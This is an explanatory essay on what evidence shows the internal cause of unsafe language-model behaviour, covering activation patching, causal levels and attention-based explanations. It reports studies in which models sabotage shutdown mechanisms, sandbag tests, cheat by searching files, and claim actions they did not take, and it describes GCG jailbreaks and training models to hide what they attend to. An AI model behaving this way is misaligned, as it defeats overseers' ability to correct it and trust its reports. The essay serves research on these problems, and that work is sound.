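# What evidence establishes the internal cause of an unsafe model behavior

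## What it means to find the internal cause of a behavior

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. Its behavior depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which are set by an automatic training process rather than by programmers. When a model does something harmful, such as recommending a dangerous dose of a medicine, its developers can see that the answer is bad, but they can't tell where it came from by reading the weights. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out by examining and altering the computations inside a network.

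An internal cause of a behavior is a part of the model's computation that affects whether the behavior occurs. People who say they have found such a cause may be making any of at least six claims, and an experiment that supports one of them can leave the others unresolved.

The interpretability team at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had long worked mainly on breaking networks down completely and describing how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported on December 3 that the team had moved toward work with more immediate uses in safety. Its focuses include finding the root causes of unwanted behavior and monitoring misalignment that a model does not put into words. The reasons for the change include incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. After such an incident,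 the developer has to explain publicly why it happened, and a wrong explanation can lead it to fix the wrong thing.

### How a transformer produces an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A separate program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the remaining steps, and most later work uses its description. Each token has a running sum of vectors, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to.

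A layer contains attention heads and an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head works out how much weight to give to that token and to each earlier one, mixes information from them in those proportions, and adds the result to the residual stream. The MLP block then works on each token separately. It consists of neurons, and a neuron, as Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe it, adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. The input settles how much of the vector goes in; the vector itself stays the same. For a given token, the stream after layer *l* is therefore

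$$h_l = h_{l-1} + \sum_j a_{l,j} + m_l$$

where $a_{l,j}$ is the contribution of head *j* and $m_l$ is the contribution of the MLP block.

Activations are the numbers that a part of the model computes while processing an input. A component is any part of the model that an investigator can examine or change separately, such as a layer, an attention head, an MLP block, a neuron, or a direction in the space of activations.

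After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final token into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(w) = \frac{e^{\ell_w}}{\sum_v e^{\ell_v}}$$

If there were only two candidates, "no" with a logit of 2 and "yes" with a logit of 1, their probabilities would be about 73% and 27%. The software usually draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the computation again for the next token.

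Because the contributions are added together, an investigator can replace one head's contribution with something else and run the rest of the network. Later layers take the altered sum as input, so the measured effect includes how they respond to the change.

### A model that gives dangerous medical advice

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned (further trained) Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on harmful medical advice. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct is a small open model from Alibaba with 36 layers of 16 attention heads each. After fine-tuning, it showed emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behavior that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. An AI judge rated 26.8% of its answers as misaligned on 168 prompts from outside its training domain.

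Haseeb and Tahir looked for the heads involved using 50 prompts, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. They averaged the activations over each answer and used the mean difference between the misaligned and aligned answers as a direction in the residual stream. Then they copied the output of one head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original model, ranked 368 heads by how far each moved the original model's residual stream at layer 23 toward that direction, and kept the top five. Whether these five heads cause the bad advice depends on what "cause" means here.

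### Six claims about the same heads

The weakest claim is that **a component's activity correlates with the behavior**. On all ten prompts that Haseeb and Tahir set aside for checking, the residual stream at layer 23 pointed more toward the misaligned direction in the fine-tuned model than in the original. Cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point the same way on a scale from −1 to 1, rose by an average of 0.0761. This shift could be a by-product. For example, dangerous advice might tend to come in a breezy tone, and the direction might track the tone.

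A stronger claim is that **the behavior needs the component**. Haseeb and Tahir tested this by having the fine-tuned model write 144 answers to nine prompts while they replaced the contributions of the five heads with those of the original model. The share of misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9%. Replacing randomly chosen heads from the same layers lowered it to 33.5% on average, so roughly a third of the drop would be expected from replacing any five heads in those layers. The difference from the random sets is 10.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 20.2. The heads matter, but more than half of the misaligned answers remain without their fine-tuned contributions, so "needs" is too strong. The word fits much better in a sister model they trained on risky financial advice, where replacing the top five heads lowered the share of misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5%,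 while random replacements left it at 55.3%.

Another claim is that **the component is enough to produce the behavior**. To test this, researchers do the reverse and copy the suspect heads into the harmless original model. Copying in all five moved the original model's residual stream 0.0164 along the misaligned direction, about a fifth of the full distance between the two models, compared with 0.0029 for a random set. This measures a shift inside the model, but the claim would require the original model to start giving dangerous answers.

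The components a behavior needs can differ from those that are enough to produce it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a toy network that responds to the words "Nobel" and "Peace". Disturbing the word vectors, an attention head or a later neuron breaks the behavior, so the behavior needs all three. Restoring only the neuron brings the behavior back, because the neuron's output contains what the earlier parts contributed. The opposite case is redundancy, where either of two heads is enough, so the behavior doesn't need a particular one.

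The claim that **the component carries the input's effect** is about a difference between two inputs. Suppose the medical model gives a dangerous answer to one question and a safe answer to another that differs by a few words. A component is a mediator if some of the effect of those words on the answer passes through it. A head might add the same push toward reckless advice whatever the user asks. Removing that head might end the bad advice, but the head cannot explain why the two questions got different answers, because its output was the same for both. Haseeb and Tahir swapped contributions between two models on identical text, so their result is evidence about what fine-tuning changed. It leaves open what in a question activates the heads.

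People often go on to claim that **the component represents a named concept or belief**, for instance that the five heads write a "harmful persona" into the residual stream. Haseeb and Tahir warn that their direction may also encode differences in content or style. When they steered the model by adding the direction to its activations, misaligned answers rose from 12 of 20 to 17 of 20. The direction therefore affects the behavior, but a direction that represented blunt overconfidence might have the same effect. The medical model also wrote both answers in every pair, which makes it harder to know what else differed between them.

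Finally, someone may claim that **training produced the component for a known reason**. The best way to test such a claim is to change something about the training and retrain the model. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, using training data that contained bad career advice. They used gradients to estimate how much each training example contributed to misalignment, then deleted a fifth of the examples and retrained the model. They did this twelve times for each choice of what to delete. Deleting a random fifth barely changed the misalignment rate of about 45%. Deleting the fifth estimated to contribute most lowered the rate to about 40%, and deleting the fifth estimated to contribute least raised it to almost 55%.

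That is good evidence that some examples matter more than others. There is less support for the intuitive explanation that the most blatantly harmful examples do the most damage. Paulo and colleagues found no significant change when they deleted the examples that a harmfulness classifier rated worst. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on subtly incorrect answers produced slightly more misalignment than training on obviously incorrect ones.

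This evidence links training data to behavior but doesn't yet show whether any particular head is involved. Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuned models reuse functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, the first long phase of training on general text. Fine-tuning can therefore cause bad advice without creating the component that produces it.

### Three levels of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies these levels to interpretability, using refusal (a model declining a request) as its example.

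Association is the lowest level. An investigator records activations *h* and tests whether they predict the outcome *y* ($p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$). A positive result shows that one can decode refusal from a layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. Joshi and colleagues recall a case from BERT, an older language model. A simple classifier could read parts of speech off BERT's activations with over 97% accuracy, yet removing the information that such classifiers use hardly affected the model's predictions.

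At the level of intervention, the investigator sets the activation to a chosen value and compares $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h}))$ with the ordinary rate. The "do" means that the investigator fixed the value rather than observing it, as at the level of association. A difference between the two rates justifies the claim that changing this activation changes refusal under the conditions tested. It does not show that the activation is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompt.

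The counterfactual level concerns one event that has already happened. For example, if a user got a harmful answer to a particular prompt, the question is whether a different activation would have led the model to refuse. Evidence from one level does not justify claims at a higher one.

| Claim | What it says of the medical model | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Goes along with the behavior | The activations differ when the answers are misaligned | Association |
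| Behavior needs it | Replacing the heads lowers the rate of misaligned answers | Intervention for a rate; counterfactual for one given answer |
| Enough to produce it | Copying the heads into the original model makes it misaligned | Intervention |
| Carries the input's effect | Part of the difference between two questions reaches the answer through the heads | Intervention |
| Represents a concept | The direction stands for recklessness | Counterfactual, and rival meanings must fail |
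| Training produced it for a known reason | Certain examples built or strengthened these heads | Intervention on the training data; counterfactual for one finished model |

Joshi and colleagues count editing a model's weights as an intervention, and by the same reasoning, so is retraining it on altered data. The row on need has two entries because "removing these heads lowers the rate" is a different claim from "without these heads, this patient would have received safe advice."

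Interventional and counterfactual questions can have different answers even when every weight in the model is open to inspection. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) traces the difference to the random draw at the end of the computation. Suppose a model's one-word answer, "yes" or "no", is dangerous with probability 60%, and replacing a head lowers this by 20 points, to 40%. If one answer from the original model was dangerous, rerunning the altered model gives a safe answer 60% of the time, but the rerun uses a new random draw. The counterfactual question is whether the original answer would have been safe if the head had been replaced and the random draw had stayed the same.

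To do this, Ravfogel and colleagues rewrite the sampling step. The model adds a random number from a Gumbel distribution to each logit and picks the token with the highest total, which gives exactly the softmax probabilities. Researchers can then infer random numbers that fit the text the model wrote and reuse them after the intervention. In the invented case, 40 of every 60 dangerous answers stay dangerous and 20 become safe, so the probability that the head made the difference to this answer is one third. Other sampling methods could give the same rates before and after the intervention but a different probability, so experiments that measure only rates cannot determine it.

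Joshi and colleagues hold that activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with an activation from another, usually lacks the assumptions that a counterfactual claim requires. This seems too strict in some cases where the question is only whether one answer would have changed. If the investigator has saved the random draws, or the model always picks the most probable token, rerunning that answer with the patch is enough. The caution does apply to claims about what the patched direction represents, because knowing that an answer would have changed does not establish this. If the honest answers in the test examples are also formal, Joshi and colleagues point out, the same direction could be interpreted as "honesty" or as "formality". This is a problem of identifiability, meaning that the evidence does not single out one explanation. More runs on the same examples will not solve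 it, but new examples that separate honesty from formality might.

Everyday research vocabulary blurs these distinctions. Joshi and colleagues treat "correlates with" as a claim about association, "mediates" and "is sufficient for" as claims about intervention, and "encodes" or "represents" as claims at the counterfactual level. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they found that 53.5% used wording that a reader could take as stronger than the method supports. In a typical case, a patching experiment finds *a* set of components with an effect, and the paper calls it "the circuit". The figure drops to 47% if conventional phrases like this are not counted as overstatements. Both figures are rough, because language models coded the claims, with humans checking part of the work, and the models agreed with one another only moderately. Joshi and colleagues also warn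 against taking the result as a sign that the findings themselves are untrustworthy.

### Convincing and faithful explanations

An explanation can be wrong about the internal cause of a behavior and still sound right. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. In the paper's example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome there, since the judge has no reason to doubt it.

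An investigator studying the medical model could easily end up in the judge's position. If asked why it recommended a dose, the model might write that the dose is standard for adults. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and that text can look like a record of the computation. *State over Tokens* (2025) reviews evidence that it often is not, since the written steps may form a valid route to the answer and still omit factors that affected it. Lindsey adds that this source of evidence may be getting worse. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

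Looking inside the model does not remove the problem, because investigators also put what they find into words. For the medical model, the explanation "five heads switch on a harmful persona" is much neater than the measured result, a fall from 38.9% to 22.9%. Researchers cannot compare such an explanation directly with the true one, so they test its faithfulness with proxy measures. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these measures rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

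Some tools now generate descriptions of activations automatically. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in plain English and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not explicitly reward faithfulness, though the descriptions read as plausible accounts of what the model is doing. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes took its situation for a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked those findings with other interpretability techniques and with varied prompts.

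## Defining the behavior and ruling out causes in the prompt

An investigator has to decide what counts as a misaligned answer and which prompts to use before looking inside a model. Haseeb and Tahir had to make both decisions before they could report that replacing five heads lowered the share of misaligned answers. If the measure tracks politeness rather than harm, the search will find the heads that control politeness.

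### Choosing an outcome measure

The outcome measure is the number that stands for the behavior. The cheapest kind looks only at the first token of the answer. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) has a very small model choose between the words KEEP and STOP in invented shutdown scenarios. For a choice like this, the natural measure is the difference in log-probability, which equals the difference between the two logits because the softmax denominator cancels:

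$$\log p(\text{KEEP}) - \log p(\text{STOP}) = \ell_{\text{KEEP}} - \ell_{\text{STOP}}$$

Measuring the logit difference between KEEP and STOP takes one run and no sampling, and it detects effects too weak to change the answer. If removing a head lowers the difference from 3 to 2, the probability of KEEP, counting only KEEP and STOP, falls from 95% to 88%. A few sampled answers would probably miss that change. But as the paper cautions, a preference for KEEP does not show that the model is motivated by self-preservation.

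The first token can also fail to show whether harm follows. In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents with tools a series of decisions about themselves, such as whether to shut down. In 35% of the 1,831 episodes with self-preserving behavior, the agent promised to take the step its user needed but never did. In another 9%, it claimed to have taken a step that it hadn't. An answer that opens with "Sure" gets the same first-token score whether the agent then shuts down or keeps working.

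A rate over repeated samples avoids this problem, since the model finishes each answer before anyone counts it. The investigator still needs a rule for what to count. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of coding tasks and looked at what seven models did next. In the runs where the models had no way to verify the request, 77% of the non-compliant responses continued the task without refusing or asking for a delay, so a count of refusals would have missed most of the behavior. Counting tool calls can also miss cases. In 13% of the self-preservation cases that Zhang and colleagues found, the agent called the expected tool but changed what it submitted, for example by leaving important information out of a report.

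Another language model usually judges whether open-ended text is harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares such judges with human labels and finds accuracy near chance when adversarial prompts distort the answers, or when the answers come from a model on which nobody had validated the judge. Altering a model's activations can also make its text odd, so a drop in judged harmfulness may mean only that the judge no longer detects the harm. Zhang and colleagues checked their judge against human labels and got a Cohen's kappa of 0.77 (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect). They also applied fixed rules to the log of tool calls. In an experiment that alters activations, the check on the judge would have to include outputs from the altered model.

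### Choosing the comparison input

An unsafe run shows the behavior and a safe run does not, and their inputs should differ as little as possible. Suppose an investigator compares these two prompts:

- "How do I poison my neighbor's dog?"
- "How do I bake my neighbor a cake?"

The model answers both prompts, and only the first answer is harmful. Now suppose one attention head outputs 8 whenever the text mentions poison and 0 otherwise. Its output separates the two runs. The head may even pass an intervention test, because copying its output from the cake run into the poison run might remove the information that the text is about poison and lead the model to write something harmless. The head detects only a topic, but these results make it look like a cause of harm. A third prompt, "How do I treat my neighbor's poisoned dog?", shows the difference, because the head outputs 8 again and the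 answer is harmless.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found this mistake in probes meant to recognize malicious requests. Probes are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. These probes had learned trigger words and the typical phrasing of instructions, and methods that only look at short word sequences performed about as well.

A better pair keeps the task the same and changes one condition. In one matched pair that Zhang and colleagues built, an agent took a short knowledge test. It deliberately gave wrong answers in 24% of episodes when doing well meant that another model would replace it and its weights would be deleted, compared with 5% without that threat.

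Even a small edit to the prompt can change more than the investigator intended. In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson studied a number-guessing task in which the model Kimi K2 Thinking often cheated by looking in the file system. When they presented the task as a casual game instead of a serious assessment, cheating fell from 76.8% to 56.5%. But the model's written reasoning also treated the task more often as a puzzle with a hidden trick. That interpretation encourages cheating, so the drop probably understates the effect of removing the assessment framing.

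Strong causes can also hide the effects of weaker ones. In another of Aditya and Gerson's scenarios, Kimi K2.5 edits a letter to investors and discovers that the company helps to surveil an ethnic minority in Myanmar, which the model often disclosed in the letter. Moving the company's business to Sweden barely changed the disclosure rate (65% to 59%), but after the ethical, legal and misrepresentation cues were removed, the same edit lowered it from 19% to 3%.

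How the investigator arrived at the prompt also matters. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) describe a problem they call circular analysis. Somebody writes a scenario in which a company threatens to discontinue the model, sees no bad behavior, and revises the scenario until some appears. The final wording produces a high rate of bad behavior partly because of luck and its own quirks. Removing the threat changes that wording, so the rate would tend to fall even if threats had no effect on the model. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced the problem by testing each revision on randomly chosen combinations of conditions.

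### Sampling error

Suppose a model gives 6 harmful answers in 30 to one prompt and 12 in 30 to another. The rate has doubled, from 20% to 40%. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{30} + \frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{30}} \approx 0.115$$

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors each way, so the true difference could be from −3 to 43 percentage points. If both prompts had a true rate of 30%, a gap this big would occur about one time in eight. With 60 harmful answers out of 300 for one prompt and 120 out of 300 for the other, the interval narrows to between 13 and 27 points.

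This arithmetic assumes independent answers. Thirty answers to three prompts provide less information than one answer to each of thirty prompts, because answers to the same prompt tend to resemble one another. Biyani and colleagues therefore calculate their intervals by resampling whole tasks. Even if none of *n* independent answers is harmful, the true rate could be as high as about 3/*n*.

The same rise in percentage points also changes the odds by different amounts depending on the starting rate. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% are both four percentage points, but the first multiplies the odds, $p/(1-p)$, by about 5.2 and the second by about 1.2. Järviniemi and colleagues report odds ratios for this reason.

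### The shutdown-resistance dispute

All of these choices came up in an argument about whether models resist being turned off. Palisade Research's *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025) describes experiments in which models solved simple math problems on a simulated computer and learned partway through that the computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 runs. Three OpenAI models sometimes sabotaged it even when the prompt told them to allow the shutdown.

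Critics replied that the instructions conflicted, since a model that allowed the shutdown couldn't finish its problems. Palisade tried four clearer wordings, and resistance fell but often persisted. OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented shutdown in 47% of tests when told to allow it even if the task was unfinished. Palisade also added a warning that the computer held the only copy of the model, which would "never run again" if it was shut down. Resistance rose substantially in every model tested. One would expect this if self-preservation played a part, but Palisade thought the models had probably recognized the situation as fictional.

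Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, July 2025) tests the two explanations by editing the prompts in a similar environment. Gemini 2.5 Pro ran 1,000 times in each condition and counted as complying only if its next action was the command that triggered the shutdown.

| Condition | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
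| Prompt says to comply with a shutdown message | 84% |
| Prompt puts shutdown above all other instructions and explains how to comply | 100% |
| Same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, over 500 runs each. The strict measure counts even saving results or reading a file as non-compliance, so Gemini's 7% compliance rate in the first row does not imply that it sabotaged the other 93% of runs. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, so the two groups' rates are not comparable.

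This is strong evidence that the conflict between instructions caused the behavior, since removing the conflict in two different ways gave the same result. It is less clear which words changed the behavior, because between the second row and the third, Rajamanoharan and Nanda both ranked the instructions and told the model to keep issuing the command. They added the latter after noticing that the model sometimes fell silent in an attempt to comply. The wipe-and-replace test is also weak evidence against a mild preference for survival, because an explicit instruction might override one. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that a mild preference is possible, and argue that the environment is too noisy to measure it.

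They also ran Palisade's clearer prompts in their own environment and found that some resistance remained. The two groups' results therefore differ at least partly because of wording. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a one-week replication in Palisade's environment, also supports this explanation. With instructions modeled on Google DeepMind's, o4-mini never resisted in 100 runs. With Palisade's instructions, it resisted in 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% of 1,000 in Palisade's own tests. BlueDot attributes the gap between those two rates to its small sample. Their confidence intervals overlap slightly, but the interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 16 percentage points, so chance alone is a somewhat weak explanation.

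Palisade's fuller reply, by Schlatter and colleagues, covers thirteen models, and Thorstad (2026) summarizes the results in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Without an instruction to allow shutdown, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user's message included that instruction, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that shutdown took priority over the task left Grok 4 at 67%, and only the most emphatic wording reduced its rate to 2%. Thorstad concludes that the problem lies largely with one model. That seems to understate the problem slightly, since o4-mini resisted in 23.4% of runs when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions.

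Palisade's evidence supports the claim that some models sabotage a shutdown after instructions most people would find clear. It does not establish a survival drive, and Palisade's researchers wrote under their post that they mostly don't find that a good explanation. Google DeepMind's evidence supports the claim that ambiguity is enough to explain the resistance in this environment. People still disagree about how reassuring that is, and every rate in the table is consistent with both sides. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that a model that resists shutdown to finish its task is already reasoning the way theorists of AI risk predicted, and that a clear instruction merely outweighs that reasoning. Someone replied that trying to finish one assigned task is no evidence of a general tendency toward self-preservation.

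Evidence from newer models partly supports both sides. Biyani and colleagues found that on one set of tasks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ignored 23% of shutdown requests when it couldn't check where they came from, and none when it could verify a signature. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the signature check, because the check came with instructions that named a trusted operator and listed the available responses. Fable 5 may have ignored some requests out of reasonable caution, as it also stopped for only 1 of 32 unauthorized requests planted in files. Yet some models verified a request and still carried on, citing unfinished work.

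When Zhang and colleagues changed the consequence the agent faced from permanent deletion to restriction, the share of episodes in which self-preservation blocked the user's desired outcome fell from 24% to 12%. The share in which the agent cited its own fate fell from 10% to 3%, while the share in which it cited the task stayed at 12%. The blocking rate fell by 39 percentage points for Claude Haiku 5.5 but barely changed for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A single explanation for all models and settings therefore looks unlikely.

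### What prompt edits can establish

A prompt edit is an intervention on the input, so if it changes the rate of a behavior by more than sampling error allows, the edited words affect the behavior under those conditions. Why they affect it is a separate question, as a second dispute shows. In *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, Gerson and Aditya studied sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test. They gave models a document saying that any model scoring above 50% in arithmetic would lose that knowledge and would not be deployed. When they edited the prompt to try to remove any hint that the user wanted a low score, sandbagging fell from 60.5% to 4.2% in DeepSeek R1 and from 31.6% to 0% in o3. They concluded that ambiguity fully explained the sandbagging.

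A researcher from an earlier study of o3 argued in the comments on *Why did my model do that?*, the companion post, that some combination of prompt edits can probably remove almost any misbehavior, so removing it does not prove that confusion was the cause. In the earlier study, o3 also sandbagged under prompts without the confusing sentence. It did so when the stated consequence was unlearning or non-deployment, but not under the control consequences. The authors conceded that their wording on o3 had been too strong, but they still regard their edits as evidence of confusion.

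Prompt edits provide even less evidence about which components carry the effect. Adding one sentence about priorities can change the activations at every later token. The sentence might act through attention heads that copy the shutdown instruction forward, neurons that weaken the push to finish the task, or hundreds of components that each contribute a little. Any of these could produce the same two rates, so an investigator has to hold the prompt fixed and change the activations to tell them apart.

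The edits still help with that work, because two prompts that differ by one sentence but produce different behavior give researchers a good pair of runs to compare. The edits also help researchers avoid mislabeling what they find. Someone who compared resisting and complying runs from Palisade's first experiment might well find a direction that separates them and call it a survival drive, when it actually tracks whether the model prioritizes the math problems.

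## What attention weights and other readings can show

An investigator can record what the model computes on each of two matched prompts without changing the computation. Such a recording is called a reading, and by itself it is evidence only of association. Attention weights are the reading most tempting to treat as an explanation, because software can display them by highlighting words in the prompt, and the highlighted words look like the reasons for the answer.

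### Why a weight is not a contribution

An attention head computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. The query of the current token *t* and the key of an earlier token *s* determine how much weight *t* gives to *s*:

$$\alpha_{t,s} = \frac{e^{q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{r \le t} e^{q_t \cdot k_r/\sqrt{d}}}$$

Here *d* is the number of entries in a query or key. The weights for each token *t* are positive and add up to 1. The head then adds a weighted sum to the residual stream:

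$$a_t = \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{t,s}\, v_s$$

The vector $v_s$ is what the head would add if it gave all its weight to token *s*. A token's contribution therefore depends on $v_s$ as much as on the weight. Suppose the outcome measure for the medical model is the logit difference between a dangerous dose and a safe one. One token has a weight of 0.9 and a value vector that would raise the difference by 0.1 at full weight, so it adds 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Another has a weight of 0.1 and a value vector that would raise the difference by 5 at full weight, so it adds 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. A display of the attention weights would highlight the first token, although the second contributes more than five times as much.

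*Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) found that in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, tokens with low attention weights can have much longer value vectors. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes accounting for vector length by measuring the length of the weighted vector, $\lVert \alpha_{t,s} v_s \rVert$. This is an improvement, but length ignores direction, so two long vectors that cancel each other out would both look important. *Contribution Weights* (2026) raises this objection and points out that a high attention weight doesn't guarantee that the value vector is long or that it points the same way as the head's output.

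A token's vector may also contain information from other tokens by the time a head reads it. Suppose a user mentions a pregnancy early in a question about a medicine, and a head in layer 3 copies that fact to the question mark at the end. If a head in layer 20 puts most of its weight on the question mark, a display of attention weights will highlight the question mark, even though the head is copying the fact about the pregnancy.

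### The dispute over attention as explanation

The best-known experiments on this question date from 2019. Most used small text classifiers with a single attention layer after a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word and carries information forward.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They ranked the words of each text by attention, by gradient (how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word) and by how much deleting the word changed the output. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated, averaged 0.37 between attention and gradients on film reviews, and about 0.3 between attention and deletion. When they replaced the recurrent network, which mixes information across words, with one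 that processes each word separately, agreement with gradients rose to about 0.65. This mixing therefore seems to cause much of the disagreement.

They also reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, changing the weights should change the prediction. For each text, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the prediction was essentially the same. Such alternatives were easy to find in most datasets. They were harder to find for hospital notes that the model classed as showing diabetes, perhaps because a few words are enough to identify the condition.

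Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set attention weights to zero and rescaled the others. Across four datasets, 84% to 90% of decisions stayed the same both when they removed the most heavily weighted item and when they instead removed a random one. They then removed items in order of importance, ranked by either attention or gradient, until the decision changed. In every model that mixed information across words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking changed the decision sooner in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. In models without this mixing, ranking by attention worked about as well as ranking by gradient, or better.

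Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the trained network that computes them. No actual model produced the alternative weights, and choosing them separately for each text made them easy to find. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one. Their first objection is good if the question is whether the alternative weights describe the model equally well. It is weaker if the question is whether the prediction needs the original weights, since replacing them tests that directly. But a prediction can stay the same after the replacement because the text contains redundant evidence, even if the model did use the highlighted word.

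Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four tests of their own:

- **Equal weights.** They forced the model to weight all words equally. On two news datasets this hardly affected performance (F1, a measure of accuracy, fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of them), so those datasets could not settle whether attention explains anything.
- **Retraining from other random starting points.** This showed how much the weights vary anyway. On the diabetes notes without a diagnosis they varied a lot, which makes Jain and Wallace's alternatives there less striking.
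- **Training a whole model to disagree.** They trained models to match the original predictions with different weights. This worked, but the weights couldn't move as far as in Jain and Wallace's search without affecting the predictions.
- **Reusing the weights.** They gave the weights to a simpler model that sees each word in isolation. On film reviews it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to disagree. The results on diabetes and on shorter reviews were similar. On a fourth dataset, about anemia, the original weights again beat equal weights (0.931 to 0.873), but weights from a model trained to disagree did just as well (0.932).

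The reuse test is good evidence that trained attention weights contain information about which words matter for the task. It is weaker evidence about why the original model made a given prediction, because it uses a different, simpler model.

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed that a developer can train a model to hide what it uses. They chose a set of forbidden words and added a penalty to the training objective:

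$$-\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{s \in \text{forbidden}} \alpha_s\Big)$$

The penalty grows as the model puts more attention on the forbidden words, and λ sets its strength. In one task, the model had to label biographies as male or female, and the pronouns determined the label. Before the penalty, a recurrent model put 96.8% of its attention on the pronouns. Afterward it put less than a millionth of a percent there and still labeled every biography correctly. Without pronouns in the text, however, its accuracy was only 63.3%.

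When Pruthi and colleagues set the remaining attention on pronouns to zero, the recurrent network's accuracy stayed above 99%, because the network had already passed the pronouns' information to neighboring words before the attention layer. A simpler model that couldn't pass information between words made the pronouns' vectors longer, which offset their small attention weights. BERT, a transformer, also learned to use the pronouns without its attention weights showing it.

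The highlighting misled people who relied on it. Pruthi and colleagues showed three graduate students the predictions of models that used gender to tell physicians from surgeons. The students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw ordinary attention weights, and 0% when they saw the manipulated weights.

The main findings on both sides have held up. Trained weights aren't arbitrary, but a high weight does not show that the prediction depended on the word, and a low weight does not show that the model ignored it. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves wrote that their results should worry anyone looking to attention for the one faithful account of a model. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both positions rest mainly on experiments. Most of those experiments used one attention layer, so their exact figures are weak evidence about a model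 with hundreds of heads. The reasons for caution still apply to transformers, which also have value vectors of different lengths and mix information between tokens.

In transformers, attention weights are more reliable for showing where information could travel, because only attention heads move information between tokens. A head that gives a token no weight takes nothing directly from it. But the size of a nonzero weight does not show how much relevant information moved, since a small weight may still carry a large contribution and a large one may carry nothing relevant.

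### Attention and harmful answers

Some recent work uses attention patterns to explain jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. *Attention Slipping* (2025) studied GCG, an automatic method that appends a string of tokens to a harmful request and adjusts the string until the model complies. Using 100 requests and 60-token strings, the paper found that attention to the request fell sharply in four models as GCG adjusted the string. It concludes that the attack suppresses the model's focus on the harmful intent.

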